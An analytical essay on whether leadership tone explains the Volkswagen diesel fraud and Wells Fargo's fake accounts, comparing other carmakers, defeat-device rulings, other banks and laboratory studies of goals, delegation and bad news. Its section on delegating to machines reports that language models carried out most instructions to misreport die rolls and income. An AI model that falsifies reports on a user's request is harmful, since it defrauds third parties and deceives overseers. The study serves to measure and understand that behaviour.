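If leaders caused the fraud at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, carmakers and banks with different leaders should have cheated less. For carmakers, the result depends on what counts as cheating. Nearly every maker's diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Many makers also tuned their cars to the official test, often lawfully. Fewer built cars to detect the test and cut emissions during it, as Volkswagen admitted doing.

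### Road emissions by manufacturer

European law allowed diesel cars to emit 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6, which was replacing it when the scandal broke. In 2016 the campaign group Transport & Environment used road tests, many of them run by governments, to compare how far different makers' Euro 6 diesels exceeded the limit.

| Maker | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
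|---|---|
| Fiat, and Suzuki cars with Fiat engines | 15 |
| Renault-Nissan | 14 |
| Opel/Vauxhall | 10 |
| Volkswagen | 2 |

No carmaker met the emissions limit on the road, and Volkswagen's cars were the cleanest. But these cars had newer engines than the EA 189 cars in the fraud, so their ranking doesn't excuse the older cars' emissions.

Volkswagen's American diesels look worse partly because the American limit was so strict, at about 43 milligrams per kilometre, less than a quarter of the Euro 5 limit. The dirtier car in the West Virginia tests emitted roughly 650 to 1,500 milligrams per kilometre on the five routes, or about four to eight times the Euro 5 limit. The average Euro 5 car in the British government's road tests emitted more than six times that limit.

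Emissions levels are therefore almost useless as evidence of a carmaker's culture. Companies with very different leaders sold cars as dirty as Volkswagen's or dirtier, and the simplest explanation is that they all faced the same weak test. High emissions across the industry may still have made cheating easier to justify, because a Volkswagen engineer could believe that rivals' cars were no cleaner.

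### When is a control a defeat device?

American and European law both define a defeat device, in similar words, as a part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and makes the emissions controls less effective in conditions drivers can normally expect. Both allow exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. But American law has long required makers to declare every such control when they apply for approval, while the European Union did not require this until 2016. Before then, a maker could break American law by hiding a control that it did not have to declare in Europe.

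Most of the European argument concerns temperature. Many diesels recirculate less exhaust gas in cold weather, which raises NOx but reduces deposits in the engine. The official European test took place at 20 to 30°C, so a car could pass it and then run with reduced emissions controls throughout a northern winter.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the ban on defeat devices broadly. In December 2020 it ruled that preventing ordinary wear or clogging does not excuse a defeat device, because the exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage. In July 2022, in the Austrian case *GSMB Invest*, the court considered Volkswagen's replacement software for the EA 189, which recirculated exhaust gas fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court held that the software was a defeat device because Europeans often drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes.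 It added that even a control that protects the engine from real danger is illegal if it would have to operate for most of the year.

The High Court in London took a much narrower view on 10 July 2026. About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars had sued manufacturers, and the trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and that its purpose, judged objectively, must be to make the emissions controls work better when it senses the test than in other driving. Both sides had agreed that the law did not require cars to meet the emissions limits outside the test.

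Suppose a car recirculates less exhaust gas whenever the air is below 10°C, both on the road and on laboratory rollers. Under the EU rulings this is a defeat device, because temperatures below 10°C are normal in Europe. The maker would need a strong safety reason to justify it. Under the English ruling it is probably lawful, because the control responds to cold and not to the test. If the maker instead set the limits at 19 and 31°C, just outside the test range, an English judge might infer that it had designed the control around the test. Cockerill called this a "boundary device" and treated it as a defeat device.

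EU rulings made after Brexit do not bind English courts. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* explains that Cockerill declined to follow *GSMB Invest* because she thought it rested on a factual error by the Austrian court and its legal reasoning was flawed. The same model of car can therefore be lawful in England and illegal in Austria, so the number of manufacturers counted as "cheating" depends partly on which country's law is applied.

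### The two devices the English court upheld

Nobody in the English case alleged that another maker had copied Volkswagen's device. The claimants challenged roughly 40 features, arguing that about seven detected the test and that the others worked well in the test but less well outside it. Cockerill thought the claimants' approach would rule out nearly every diesel of the period, since it would cover even a tiny, momentary reduction in exhaust gas recirculation at −10°C. She also wrote that some manufacturers' arguments came close to letting them do whatever they liked as long as a car passed the test.

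The device she upheld against Mercedes controlled the engine's coolant temperature. Normally a wax thermostat lets coolant into the radiator when the engine reaches 95°C. The device lowered that threshold to 70°C, which kept the engine cooler and could delay settings that reduced gas recirculation as the engine warmed up. It worked only when the outside air was between 15 and 35°C, a little wider than the test's range. After a start at test temperatures, it also ran on a timer of 1,300 to 1,600 seconds, and the test lasted 1,180 seconds.

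Mercedes argued that the device held the engine at a "sweet spot" for reducing both NOx and soot. Cockerill found nothing in documents from the time to support this, and Mercedes had earlier told the German regulator that the device was there to protect the engine. She thought the settings fitted the test too closely to be a coincidence, but wrote that this was "not a conclusion of intent to cheat the test" and that Mercedes had quite likely tuned the car to the test with some other benefits also in mind. Tests on the sample car did not prove that this tuning made its controls less effective on the road.

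In some older Peugeot and Citroën cars, the other device split the main injection of fuel into two. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling about damages, summarises the evidence. Splitting the injection reduced noise and soot as well as NOx, and Cockerill accepted that reducing noise and soot was its main purpose. But the conditions that switched the device on coincided with the motorway section of the test, and in the road tests it ran for only one second.

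TTNews' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case* reports that, by Volkswagen's count, the court upheld only two of 38 allegations. The judge, Cockerill, also set out what she would have found if she had interpreted the law more broadly.

| Maker | Allegations | Upheld | Upheld on the wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
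| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ford | 6 | 0 | None in Constable's count |

According to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the wider reading would cover devices in every lead maker's cars, so Ford's position is less clear than the table suggests. For Mercedes, the single success would be a different device, in two of its four sample cars, according to *Judgment handed down in Diesel Emissions litigation* (2026) by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the company.

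The carmakers can point out that about two-thirds of the allegations fail even on the wider reading. But according to Leigh Day (2026), one of the claimants' law firms, the successful ones would be spread over 12 of the 20 sample cars, compared with the three in which the court found a prohibited device.

The judgment is useful evidence that tuning cars to the test was widespread, but poor evidence about leadership. Mercedes called none of its engineers or managers as witnesses. The claimants asked Cockerill to infer that the company had deliberately given up cleaner driving for fuel economy and a sportier feel. On the coolant device, she refused to hold the absence of two named managers against Mercedes because they seemed unlikely to have known about it. She decided what the devices did and could infer their purpose from that, so the result did not depend on who had asked for them or whether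 anyone had objected.

A firm's own culture explains only a modest part of lawful tuning for emissions tests. Every carmaker had to pass the same test, and any that judged its engineers by the results would have encouraged such tuning. Culture might explain how far each one went, for instance whether managers cared about emissions in winter driving as well as in the laboratory.

On 7 October 2026 the carmakers asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and the claimants warned that their insurance might not cover the bill, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. The next day Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, as Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported. They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal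 Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) said they would. Constable had already postponed the damages trial for every lead maker except Mercedes. In November Mercedes told the court that it owed buyers nothing because they had suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

### Manufacturers that went further

American authorities looked harder at other diesels after 2015, and found more than aggressive tuning.

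| Company | Outcome in the United States | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler's American arm | Pleaded guilty in 2022 and paid about $300 million, after civil settlements worth about $800 million | Set controls on about 100,000 Jeeps and Ram pickups to emit less in official tests than in normal driving, and misled regulators |
| Daimler, then the owner of Mercedes | Agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion, without admitting liability | Allegedly sold about 250,000 cars and vans with undeclared controls and defeat devices |
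| Cummins, an engine maker | Agreed in 2023 to a $1.675 billion penalty, without admitting wrongdoing | Allegedly used defeat devices in 630,000 Ram pickup engines and undeclared controls in 330,000 more |
| Hino, a truck maker and then a Toyota subsidiary | Pleaded guilty in 2025 as part of a settlement worth about $1.6 billion | Altered or invented emissions data for more than 100,000 engines |

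Fiat Chrysler's case is the closest to Volkswagen's. Prosecutors alleged that its engineers called one of their methods "cycle detection". Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X that made the car clean its NOx trap less once it had run longer than an official test.

Another suspicious case involved the Opel Zafira, a front-wheel-drive car. Swiss researchers found that it met the NOx limit with only its front wheels turning, as on test rollers. When the back wheels turned too, as on a road, it emitted two to four times the limit. Opel denied using a defeat device and later paid a €64.8 million fine in Germany.

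The evidence of deliberate deception at Daimler and Cummins is weaker, because both settled without admitting it. Daimler said in 2024 that American prosecutors had closed their criminal investigation without charges. In Germany, it paid €870 million in 2019 for negligent supervision, the kind of offence for which Volkswagen paid €1 billion. Cummins said it had found no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith.

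Hino's staff falsified test results themselves, whereas Volkswagen used software that detected when a car was being tested. When Hino disclosed the misconduct in 2022, it blamed its failure to deal with internal pressure to reach targets and meet schedules. An outside committee traced the falsification back to at least 2003 and reported that employees found it hard to tell superiors that something could not be done. Volkswagen's internal inquiry heard much the same about its engine department. Hino's managers had never worked under Ferdinand Piëch or Martin Winterkorn, so this kind of fraud cannot have required those two men's personalities. The similarity supports the broader explanation that people cheat when they cannot safely report that a target is out of reach.

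Mazda faced a conflict like Volkswagen's when it planned to sell a diesel in America without urea treatment. In January 2014 it postponed the car because it could not yet offer the right balance of fuel economy and performance. The diesel it finally sold there in 2019 used urea. Mazda had staked less on American diesels than Volkswagen, so it had less to lose by postponing. Still, its decision shows that a carmaker with this problem could choose to meet the American rules late.

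A firm's own culture could explain more about deliberate test detection than about the other practices, since not all competitors under the same rules used it. It is hard to say how much more, because researchers and regulators examined Volkswagen's software far more closely than most rivals', and nobody had measured, before the frauds came out, how these companies treated bad news. Counting Fiat Chrysler among the cheats does not show what would have happened under gentler leaders, because its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, was also known as a demanding boss.

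### Settlements in 1974 and 1998

Carmakers had exploited emissions tests long before Winterkorn set his targets. In 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle an EPA complaint about some 25,000 cars from the 1973 model year. The cars had undeclared switches that turned off part of the emissions controls at low temperatures. Like the devices in the recent European cases, the switches responded to temperature and did not identify a test. Piëch was working at Audi at the time and did not run Volkswagen until 19 years later.

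In 1998 seven makers of truck engines, including Cummins, Caterpillar, Volvo and Renault's truck business, settled with American authorities over about 1.3 million engines. The EPA said their software kept emissions down in the official test but switched to a fuel-saving mode during steady motorway driving, when NOx could reach three times the limit. The companies denied wrongdoing. They paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend money on cleaner engines and other measures, bringing the total to about $1 billion.

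The seven companies had about 95% of the American market for heavy diesel engines. When companies that hold almost a whole market behave the same way, differences between their chief executives are an unlikely cause. A better explanation is that truck buyers wanted fuel economy, and a company that kept its engines clean on the motorway would have lost customers to those that did not.

In 2006, Volkswagen's managers could have known from these settlements that regulators treated software of this general kind as illegal, since regulators had publicly done so eight years earlier across almost an entire industry. But the penalties were small compared with sales, so a manager could also have learned that a company could afford to get caught. Cummins settled in 1998 and again 25 years later, which might reflect a lasting culture at the company, or only that its customers still wanted economical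 engines.

### The cartel in emissions technology

Besides responding separately to the same test, German carmakers colluded on exhaust-cleaning technology. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had done so from June 2009 to October 2014. At technical meetings, they agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far cars should travel between refills. The Commission concluded that they all had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to use it.

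All the companies admitted taking part in the cartel. Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

Competition normally gives a company a reason to outdo its rivals, but here the rivals had agreed not to outdo each other. An Audi engineer who proposed a bigger AdBlue tank would have been arguing against an understanding among three corporate groups as well as his own managers. This makes it harder to blame the small tanks in Audi's larger diesels on Audi's culture alone.

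The decision explains less about the fraud itself. When the Commission opened the case in 2018, it said it had no indication that the companies had coordinated their use of defeat devices. The period it punished also began more than two years after Volkswagen's engineers received approval for the EA 189 software, so this collusion cannot have caused the approval. The carmakers shared a norm of doing no more than the law required, but Volkswagen's engineers fell short of the law itself.

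### Sales practices at other banks

After the Wells Fargo settlements in September 2016, the OCC reviewed sales practices at more than 40 large and midsize banks. Its head, Joseph Otting, told Congress in 2018 that examiners had found no systemic problem of employees opening accounts without customers' consent. They found some unauthorized accounts and traced them to short-term sales promotions, weak procedures for opening and closing accounts, and misconduct by individual employees. The agency did not publish the full findings or name the banks.

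The OCC's review suggests that Wells Fargo was unusual, but its timing is a serious weakness. It began after the scandal had alarmed other banks, so they had time to change their goals and tidy their records. The OCC had also missed the problem at Wells Fargo for years, so its reassuring result deserves some caution.

Later cases showed that fake accounts were not unique to Wells Fargo. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, fined U.S. Bank $37.5 million in 2022 after finding that employees under sales pressure had opened accounts without permission. In 2023 it found that Bank of America employees had applied for credit cards without customers' consent to reach sales goals. Fifth Third Bank agreed to a penalty over similar allegations in 2024.

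Fifth Third said it had identified fewer than 1,100 unauthorised accounts among about 10 million opened from 2010 to 2016, or roughly 0.01%. Wells Fargo's second review flagged about 2.1% of accounts, nearly 200 times the rate. The figures aren't equivalent, because Fifth Third was counting cases it had confirmed while defending itself, and Wells Fargo's total included accounts that were merely unused. But even if only a tenth of Wells Fargo's flagged accounts were fake, its rate would still be almost 20 times Fifth Third's.

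Ordinary sales goals therefore seem to produce some fake accounts at any large bank, whoever runs it. Management may explain more of the misconduct at Wells Fargo than at Volkswagen, because Wells Fargo differed more from other banks in the scale of its fake accounts than Volkswagen differed from other carmakers in the road measurements. But this difference doesn't show how much was due to the tone Wells Fargo's executives set, because they also set unusually demanding sales goals and kept raising them. Separating the two effects would require comparing two banks with equally hard goals, only one of which welcomed complaints about them. Neither the OCC's review nor the later cases include such a pair.

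## Experiments on goals, delegation and bad news

Laboratory experiments provide a comparison that real banks and carmakers don't. Researchers assign similar people at random to different goals or leaders, so they can attribute a difference in cheating to the goal or the leader. Most participants are students or online volunteers playing for small sums, so the results are better evidence that a cause exists than of how strong it is inside a company.

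### Targets and false reports

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) ran the best-known experiment on goals and lying, reported in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*. In each of seven rounds, they gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. They told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round, and a third had the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. Nine words was a hard goal, since it marked the top tenth of performance in a pilot study.

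The students then checked their own words against a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. The researchers left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so a lie seemed impossible to trace. But each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

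| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Students who overstated at least one round | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Rounds with eight valid words reported as nine or more | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

About seven in ten students never overstated their results, even with money at stake. Those who did tended to lie when they were closer to the goal. Students with a goal who lied about some missed rounds and admitted others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds they reported honestly. Only one student took money, a single dollar, for a round they admitted missing. The others who took unearned money first claimed to have met the goal.

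The evidence is stronger for the paid goal than for the unpaid one. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. On the more usual two-sided test, the difference between the unpaid goal and "do your best" would miss the conventional threshold. The two groups with goals also did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the money added.

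In *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (2017, revised June 2026), Chao and Larkin tried to separate the effects of different features of a goal system. They found that a target alone produced very little cheating, but that cheating rose substantially when they framed the goal as a comparison with other people or paid more for each extra unit of performance. Wells Fargo's goal system combined all three features.

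How people are paid for meeting a target also matters. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon gave a similar word game to 158 business and economics students at a Canadian university. One group earned 40 cents a word. Another earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, and nothing otherwise. A third competed for the same $3.60, which went to those whose reported results were in roughly the top 15% of their session.

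Suppose a student has found eight words. At 40 cents a word, inventing a ninth earns another 40 cents. Under the target, the same lie earns $3.60. Cadsby and colleagues express this in a simple model. If a student has made q words, the target is t and the bonus is B, the student cheats when

U(B) > G(t − q)

where U is the value the student puts on the bonus and G is the guilt from inventing the missing words. The bonus is the same however large the lie, while guilt stays the same or grows with it, so the temptation is greatest just below the target. The results fitted this prediction closely. Each further word by which a student fell short cut the odds of cheating by about three-quarters.

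Students paid by target over-claimed more than two and a half times as many words as students in either of the other groups, although all three groups were about equally productive. But the researchers ran only one session for each type of pay, so if something unusual happened in one session, such as a student cheating where others could see, it would look like an effect of the pay.

### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

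Most research on goals has concerned their benefits. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had found by 1990, after reviewing nearly 400 studies, that specific, difficult goals usually raise performance. *Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 paper by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, argued that managers were over-prescribing goals and that the harmful side effects were systematic. One of its examples was the Ford Pinto, a small car that management wanted to weigh less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. According to CBS News, the designers met both goals partly by putting the fuel tank in a vulnerable place, and some Pintos exploded when other cars hit them from behind.

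Locke and Latham accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and abandoning good scholarship. They wrote of the word-game experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" The critics replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that it was not typical, because most experiments on goals give people no opportunity to cheat. This is a good answer, because hundreds of studies in which nobody could lie can't show that goals don't cause lying.

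Locke and Latham made the stronger argument about anecdotes. In the same reply, Ordóñez and colleagues described how General Motors, which had 28.2% of the American market in 2002, set a goal of 29%. Its executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company offered interest-free loans to reach the goal and lost money. But General Motors had many other problems, and a story chosen because it ended badly can't show what the goal contributed to the losses.

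Later experiments give the critics partial support. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a 2014 study in which 159 undergraduates did a series of tasks for money, and more of them cheated when given high goals. Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, repeated and extended an American experiment of similar design with 101 people. Over five rounds, some were told to do their best, while others had goals that were high throughout or kept rising. Keith did not find the expected effect on unethical behaviour, although people with rising goals thought them less fair and felt less committed to them. With only about 34 people for each type of goal, the experiment had about a four in ten chance of missing an effect as large as the 2004 gap between "do your best" and the paid goal.

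The finding about near misses may also depend on people's pace of progress toward the goal. Nishioka (2018), in *Goal-setting and unethical behavior*, predicted that just missing a goal would tempt people whose progress had been steady or speeding up, but would matter less to those who were slowing down. Two experiments gave this prediction some support.

The kind of goal also seems to matter. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) compared goals for results with learning goals, which ask people to work out how to do a task well. Learning goals led to less unethical behaviour without reducing performance. If this holds in companies, a leader can be demanding without creating the same temptation to cheat. But a learning goal would not have helped Volkswagen's engineers decide what to do once they had learned that the engine could not pass emissions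 tests at the intended price.

### Leaving the choice to someone else

Having to meet a target tempts people to cheat. Delegation lets the person who set the target benefit from misconduct without choosing it. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) tested this effect of delegation in three laboratory experiments. Participants acting as principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Agents earned more when more principals hired them, so they had a reason to share very little.

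Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decisions, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals could get this result without asking for it, simply by continuing to hire the agents who produced the best returns. A company that promotes managers on results alone could likewise fill its senior posts with people who cut corners, even if no leader wanted that. However, the experiment's rules allowed agents to be selfish, and doing that is much easier than forging a signature.

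*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegating a decision protects the person who delegates it from punishment. People played in groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, give nine each to themselves and the second player and one each to the other two, or let the second player choose between these splits. One of the two players with no say in the split could then pay to take points away from the others.

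When the second player made the unfair choice, the other players mainly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. First players also delegated much more often when punishment was possible. They avoided blame this way even though the others could see that they had handed over the decision and stood to gain from it. Leaders therefore have a reason to leave awkward choices to subordinates even when doing so gives them no legal advantage.

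### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) created a simple form of plausible deniability. In the basic version of their game, a student chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Fourteen of 19 students (74%) chose the equal split. In a second version, students saw their own payments but not the stranger's. The payments were equally likely to be the same as before or to make the $6 option better for the stranger too. Students could find out which by clicking a button, for free.

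Fourteen of the 32 students in the second version did not click. Of the 16 whose choice was in fact the same as in the basic game, only six (38%) chose the equal split. Many people who were fair when they knew the consequences took the extra dollar when they could avoid knowing.

These groups were tiny, but other researchers have repeated the game many times. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided the free information, and having the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. This drop is less than half the original difference, but it is well established.

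The experiment also doesn't rule out innocent ignorance, since some people may not click because they are careless or in a hurry. Not clicking would probably not count as willful blindness in an American court, because the chance of harming the stranger is only 50%.

Excuses like this may also work less well between people who have dealt with each other before. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (2010) describes experiments in which players had an excuse for not repaying somebody who had trusted them, and most did not use it. A manager may find it harder to stay ignorant when doing so harms a colleague who has done them favours than when it harms a driver or bank customer they have never met.

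### Vague goals for machines

The largest of these delegation experiments concerned instructions to computers. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people roll a die in private and report the result. Each of the ten rolls paid the reported number in cents, so an honest person would expect to make 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would make 60.

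In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. They instructed the machine in one of three ways:

- They wrote out which number it should report for each possible roll.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

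About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75% for those who wrote out the rules, 50% for those who chose examples and 15% for those who used the dial. A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. To cheat with written rules, a person had to tell the machine to report a two as a six, whereas a person using the dial only had to say that they cared about profit.

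This is the clearest experimental evidence that people ask for more dishonesty when they can leave the method unstated. But unlike the rules, the dial also had five positions between the two extremes. This made it easy to be a little dishonest, and some people may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. Köbis and colleagues checked for this by comparing the numbers the machines would report, and their main findings held.

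The people using the dial also chose the goal for their own gain and knew the machine would follow it. An executive who sets a sales target may expect staff to meet it through real sales. The experiment therefore applies more to leaders who suspect what their target will lead to than to those who have no idea.

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. The version published in *Nature*, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The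 machines carried out about 60% to 95%, depending on whether the task was reporting die rolls or declaring income for tax.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Three of the four usually kept cheating on the die rolls when the researchers added a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most.

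The human agents' refusals matter for the tone-at-the-top explanation because they show that people told to cheat by a stranger often won't, even when refusing costs them a little. If a company's staff do comply, something about the company must be overcoming their reluctance, such as fear, loyalty, habit or the sense that everybody else is doing it.

### Leaders, bankers and moral reminders

Leaders may influence how honestly their staff behave, but in real companies it is hard to tell whether dishonest leaders corrupt their staff or dishonest people choose to work for them. D'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, avoided this problem by forming groups in a laboratory and appointing leaders at random. The groups competed, and members could raise their group's earnings by reporting dishonestly, which left participants worse off overall. Some leaders could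 make statements to their group, and some could decide how to divide money among its members.

Groups with active leaders were significantly more dishonest. Groups were also more dishonest if their leader had probably cheated earlier in the experiment. Leaders influenced followers more through their statements than through their power over money. This supports the idea that staff respond to what a leader seems to want as well as to the pay formula. But these leaders could openly encourage cheating, so their influence was not always implicit. They also spent only a short time with their followers and could not dismiss them.

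A whole industry's culture might have a similar effect. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times and report the results online. Each winning toss could earn them $20. Beforehand, half of them answered questions about their jobs and the other half about subjects such as their leisure time. Those asked about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, while the others reported 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Nobody could tell who had lied, but the gap implied that some had. Asking people in other professions about their jobs did not make them more dishonest.

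Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific and found no significant increase in dishonesty when the bankers thought about their work. Cohn and his colleagues replied that many banks had refused to take part, and that those that agreed might have been unusually honest. That is possible, but the original finding also came from a single bank that agreed to take part. The two studies suggest that banking does not make people dishonest in general, but leave open whether some banks do. That fits what regulators reported when they compared Wells Fargo with its rivals.

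Replications have also weakened the evidence that ethics reminders reduce cheating. In a much-cited experiment, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a later task than people who recalled books they had read. Teams at many laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants, following a plan published in advance, and found that the moral reminder had no observable effect on cheating (Medical Xpress, 2018). This casts doubt on the value of ethics posters and annual emails, although a reminder from a boss who controls promotions may work differently from one given by a researcher.

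### Why bad news travels badly

Rosen and Tesser (1970), in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, showed that people hold back bad news even when they are not to blame for it. In one experiment, a student took a phone message asking another participant to call home about either very good or very bad news. When that participant arrived, the student was more likely to mention that the news was good than that it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, after the expression "keeping mum".

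People may be reluctant to give bad news because upsetting somebody is unpleasant, or because they worry about how they look when they do it. Bond and Anderson (1987) tested this by asking volunteers to give a stranger the results of an intelligence test. Volunteers took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when the stranger could see them, but the delay disappeared when the stranger could not. They seemed more concerned about how they looked than about the stranger's feelings, which suggests that anonymous reporting lines should help, as long as they are really anonymous.

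People who deliver bad news have some reason to worry about how they will look. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reported 11 experiments on this. In the first, another person told participants the result of a random draw. Participants who had lost liked the messenger less, although the messenger had no influence on the draw. They did not dislike bystanders in the same way. Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and their dislike was associated with a belief that the messenger had bad motives. They disliked the messenger less when they learned that the messenger meant well.

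Subordinates may keep quiet even when their leader doesn't have Piëch's or Winterkorn's temper. An ordinary person who hears bad news without complaint may still dislike whoever brings it, and ordinary subordinates will be slow to bring it anyway. It is rational for a leader to go looking for bad news, because one who waits for it will usually hear too little. The experiments also suggest that messengers suffer more for bringing a surprise than for reporting a problem the boss already expected, which is a reason to report trouble early.

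### From the laboratory to the company

The best-supported causal claim is that a hard target makes some people misreport their results, especially when it comes with a bonus or a ranking and they fall just short. There is also good evidence that people delegate or choose not to know things so they can get selfish or dishonest results with less harm to their conscience or reputation. The evidence that leaders make followers less honest is weaker, because it comes mainly from a single experiment by d'Adda and colleagues. Researchers have also shown that people are slow to deliver bad news and dislike those who deliver it, but the news in these studies was about phone calls, test scores and lotteries.

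None of these experiments combines goals, delegation and bad news. In the word games, students couldn't ask the researchers to lower the nine-word goal, whereas Volkswagen's engineers did object and some Wells Fargo managers spent years asking for easier targets. In the experiments on bad news, the messengers couldn't hide the problem by cheating. Those experiments therefore can't show that a leader who punishes bad news gets more fraud, which is the central claim of the tone-at-the-top explanation.

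The stakes were also small. Always reporting a six earned an extra 25 cents, the bankers could earn at most $200, and students who invented words risked no penalty. People might cheat more when a salary or career is at stake, but less when they risk prison, as the Volkswagen engineers did. The net effect would depend on whether people fear missing the target more than being caught.

The tasks lasted about an hour, too short for a small lie to grow. The closest these studies came to testing escalation was a series of five or seven rounds. At Wells Fargo, fake sales in one year raised the goal for the next, and at Volkswagen each new head of engine development inherited a fraud that would be damaging to admit. The experiments may help explain why someone who found eight words first claims nine, but they offer little evidence about why an organisation would continue a fraud for nine years.

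Strangers in a laboratory also have no colleagues to protect and no boss they will see again. Having colleagues might make cheating easier, because it feels like helping the team, or harder, because one of them might find out. Cheating in the experiments usually took money from a research budget or a few dollars from an anonymous participant, so the cheaters may have felt less guilt than a banker would about cheating a customer they knew.

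A better test would give many groups the same goal, one they could not meet without cheating, and randomly assign each group a leader who either welcomed or punished early admissions that the goal was impossible. If the groups with welcoming leaders cheated less, tone would have an effect separate from that of the goal. If they cheated just as much, changing the goal would be a better way to reduce cheating than changing the tone.

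## Tone at the top as a compliance rule, and the field studies that test it

American regulators made tone at the top a rule for companies without waiting for such a test. The rule grew out of accounting fraud. In 1985 five accounting and finance associations set up the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), better known as the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James Treadway. It studied 119 SEC enforcement actions brought over companies' accounts between 1981 and 1986, and concluded that the tone set by top management was "the most important factor contributing to the integrity of the financial reporting process".

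### The Treadway Commission's evidence

The evidence was weaker than this conclusion suggests. The commission found the same pressures and opportunities for fraud "to some extent in all companies", so these can't by themselves explain why only some companies cheated. It mostly studied known frauds, without a matched group of honest companies for comparison, and said it could not count undetected frauds.

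The commission made one comparison, of how many companies had audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. About 85% of public companies had one, against 69% of the companies in the fraud cases where the commission could check. It thought the other 39 companies in its sample probably had none, which would put the true share at about 46%. A watchful committee may have deterred fraud, but a dishonest chief executive may also have avoided setting one up.

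In a large majority of the cases, senior executives had committed the fraud themselves. This differs greatly from a leader setting targets that push subordinates to cheat without being ordered to, but the commission recognised that kind of pressure too. Its list of causes included profit goals that headquarters set without regard to actual conditions, and it noted that many frauds grew out of earlier acts that were only questionable. It left environmental violations outside its definition of fraud, though it expected a good tone to reduce them as well. Applying its conclusion to Volkswagen relies on that expectation, which the commission did not test.

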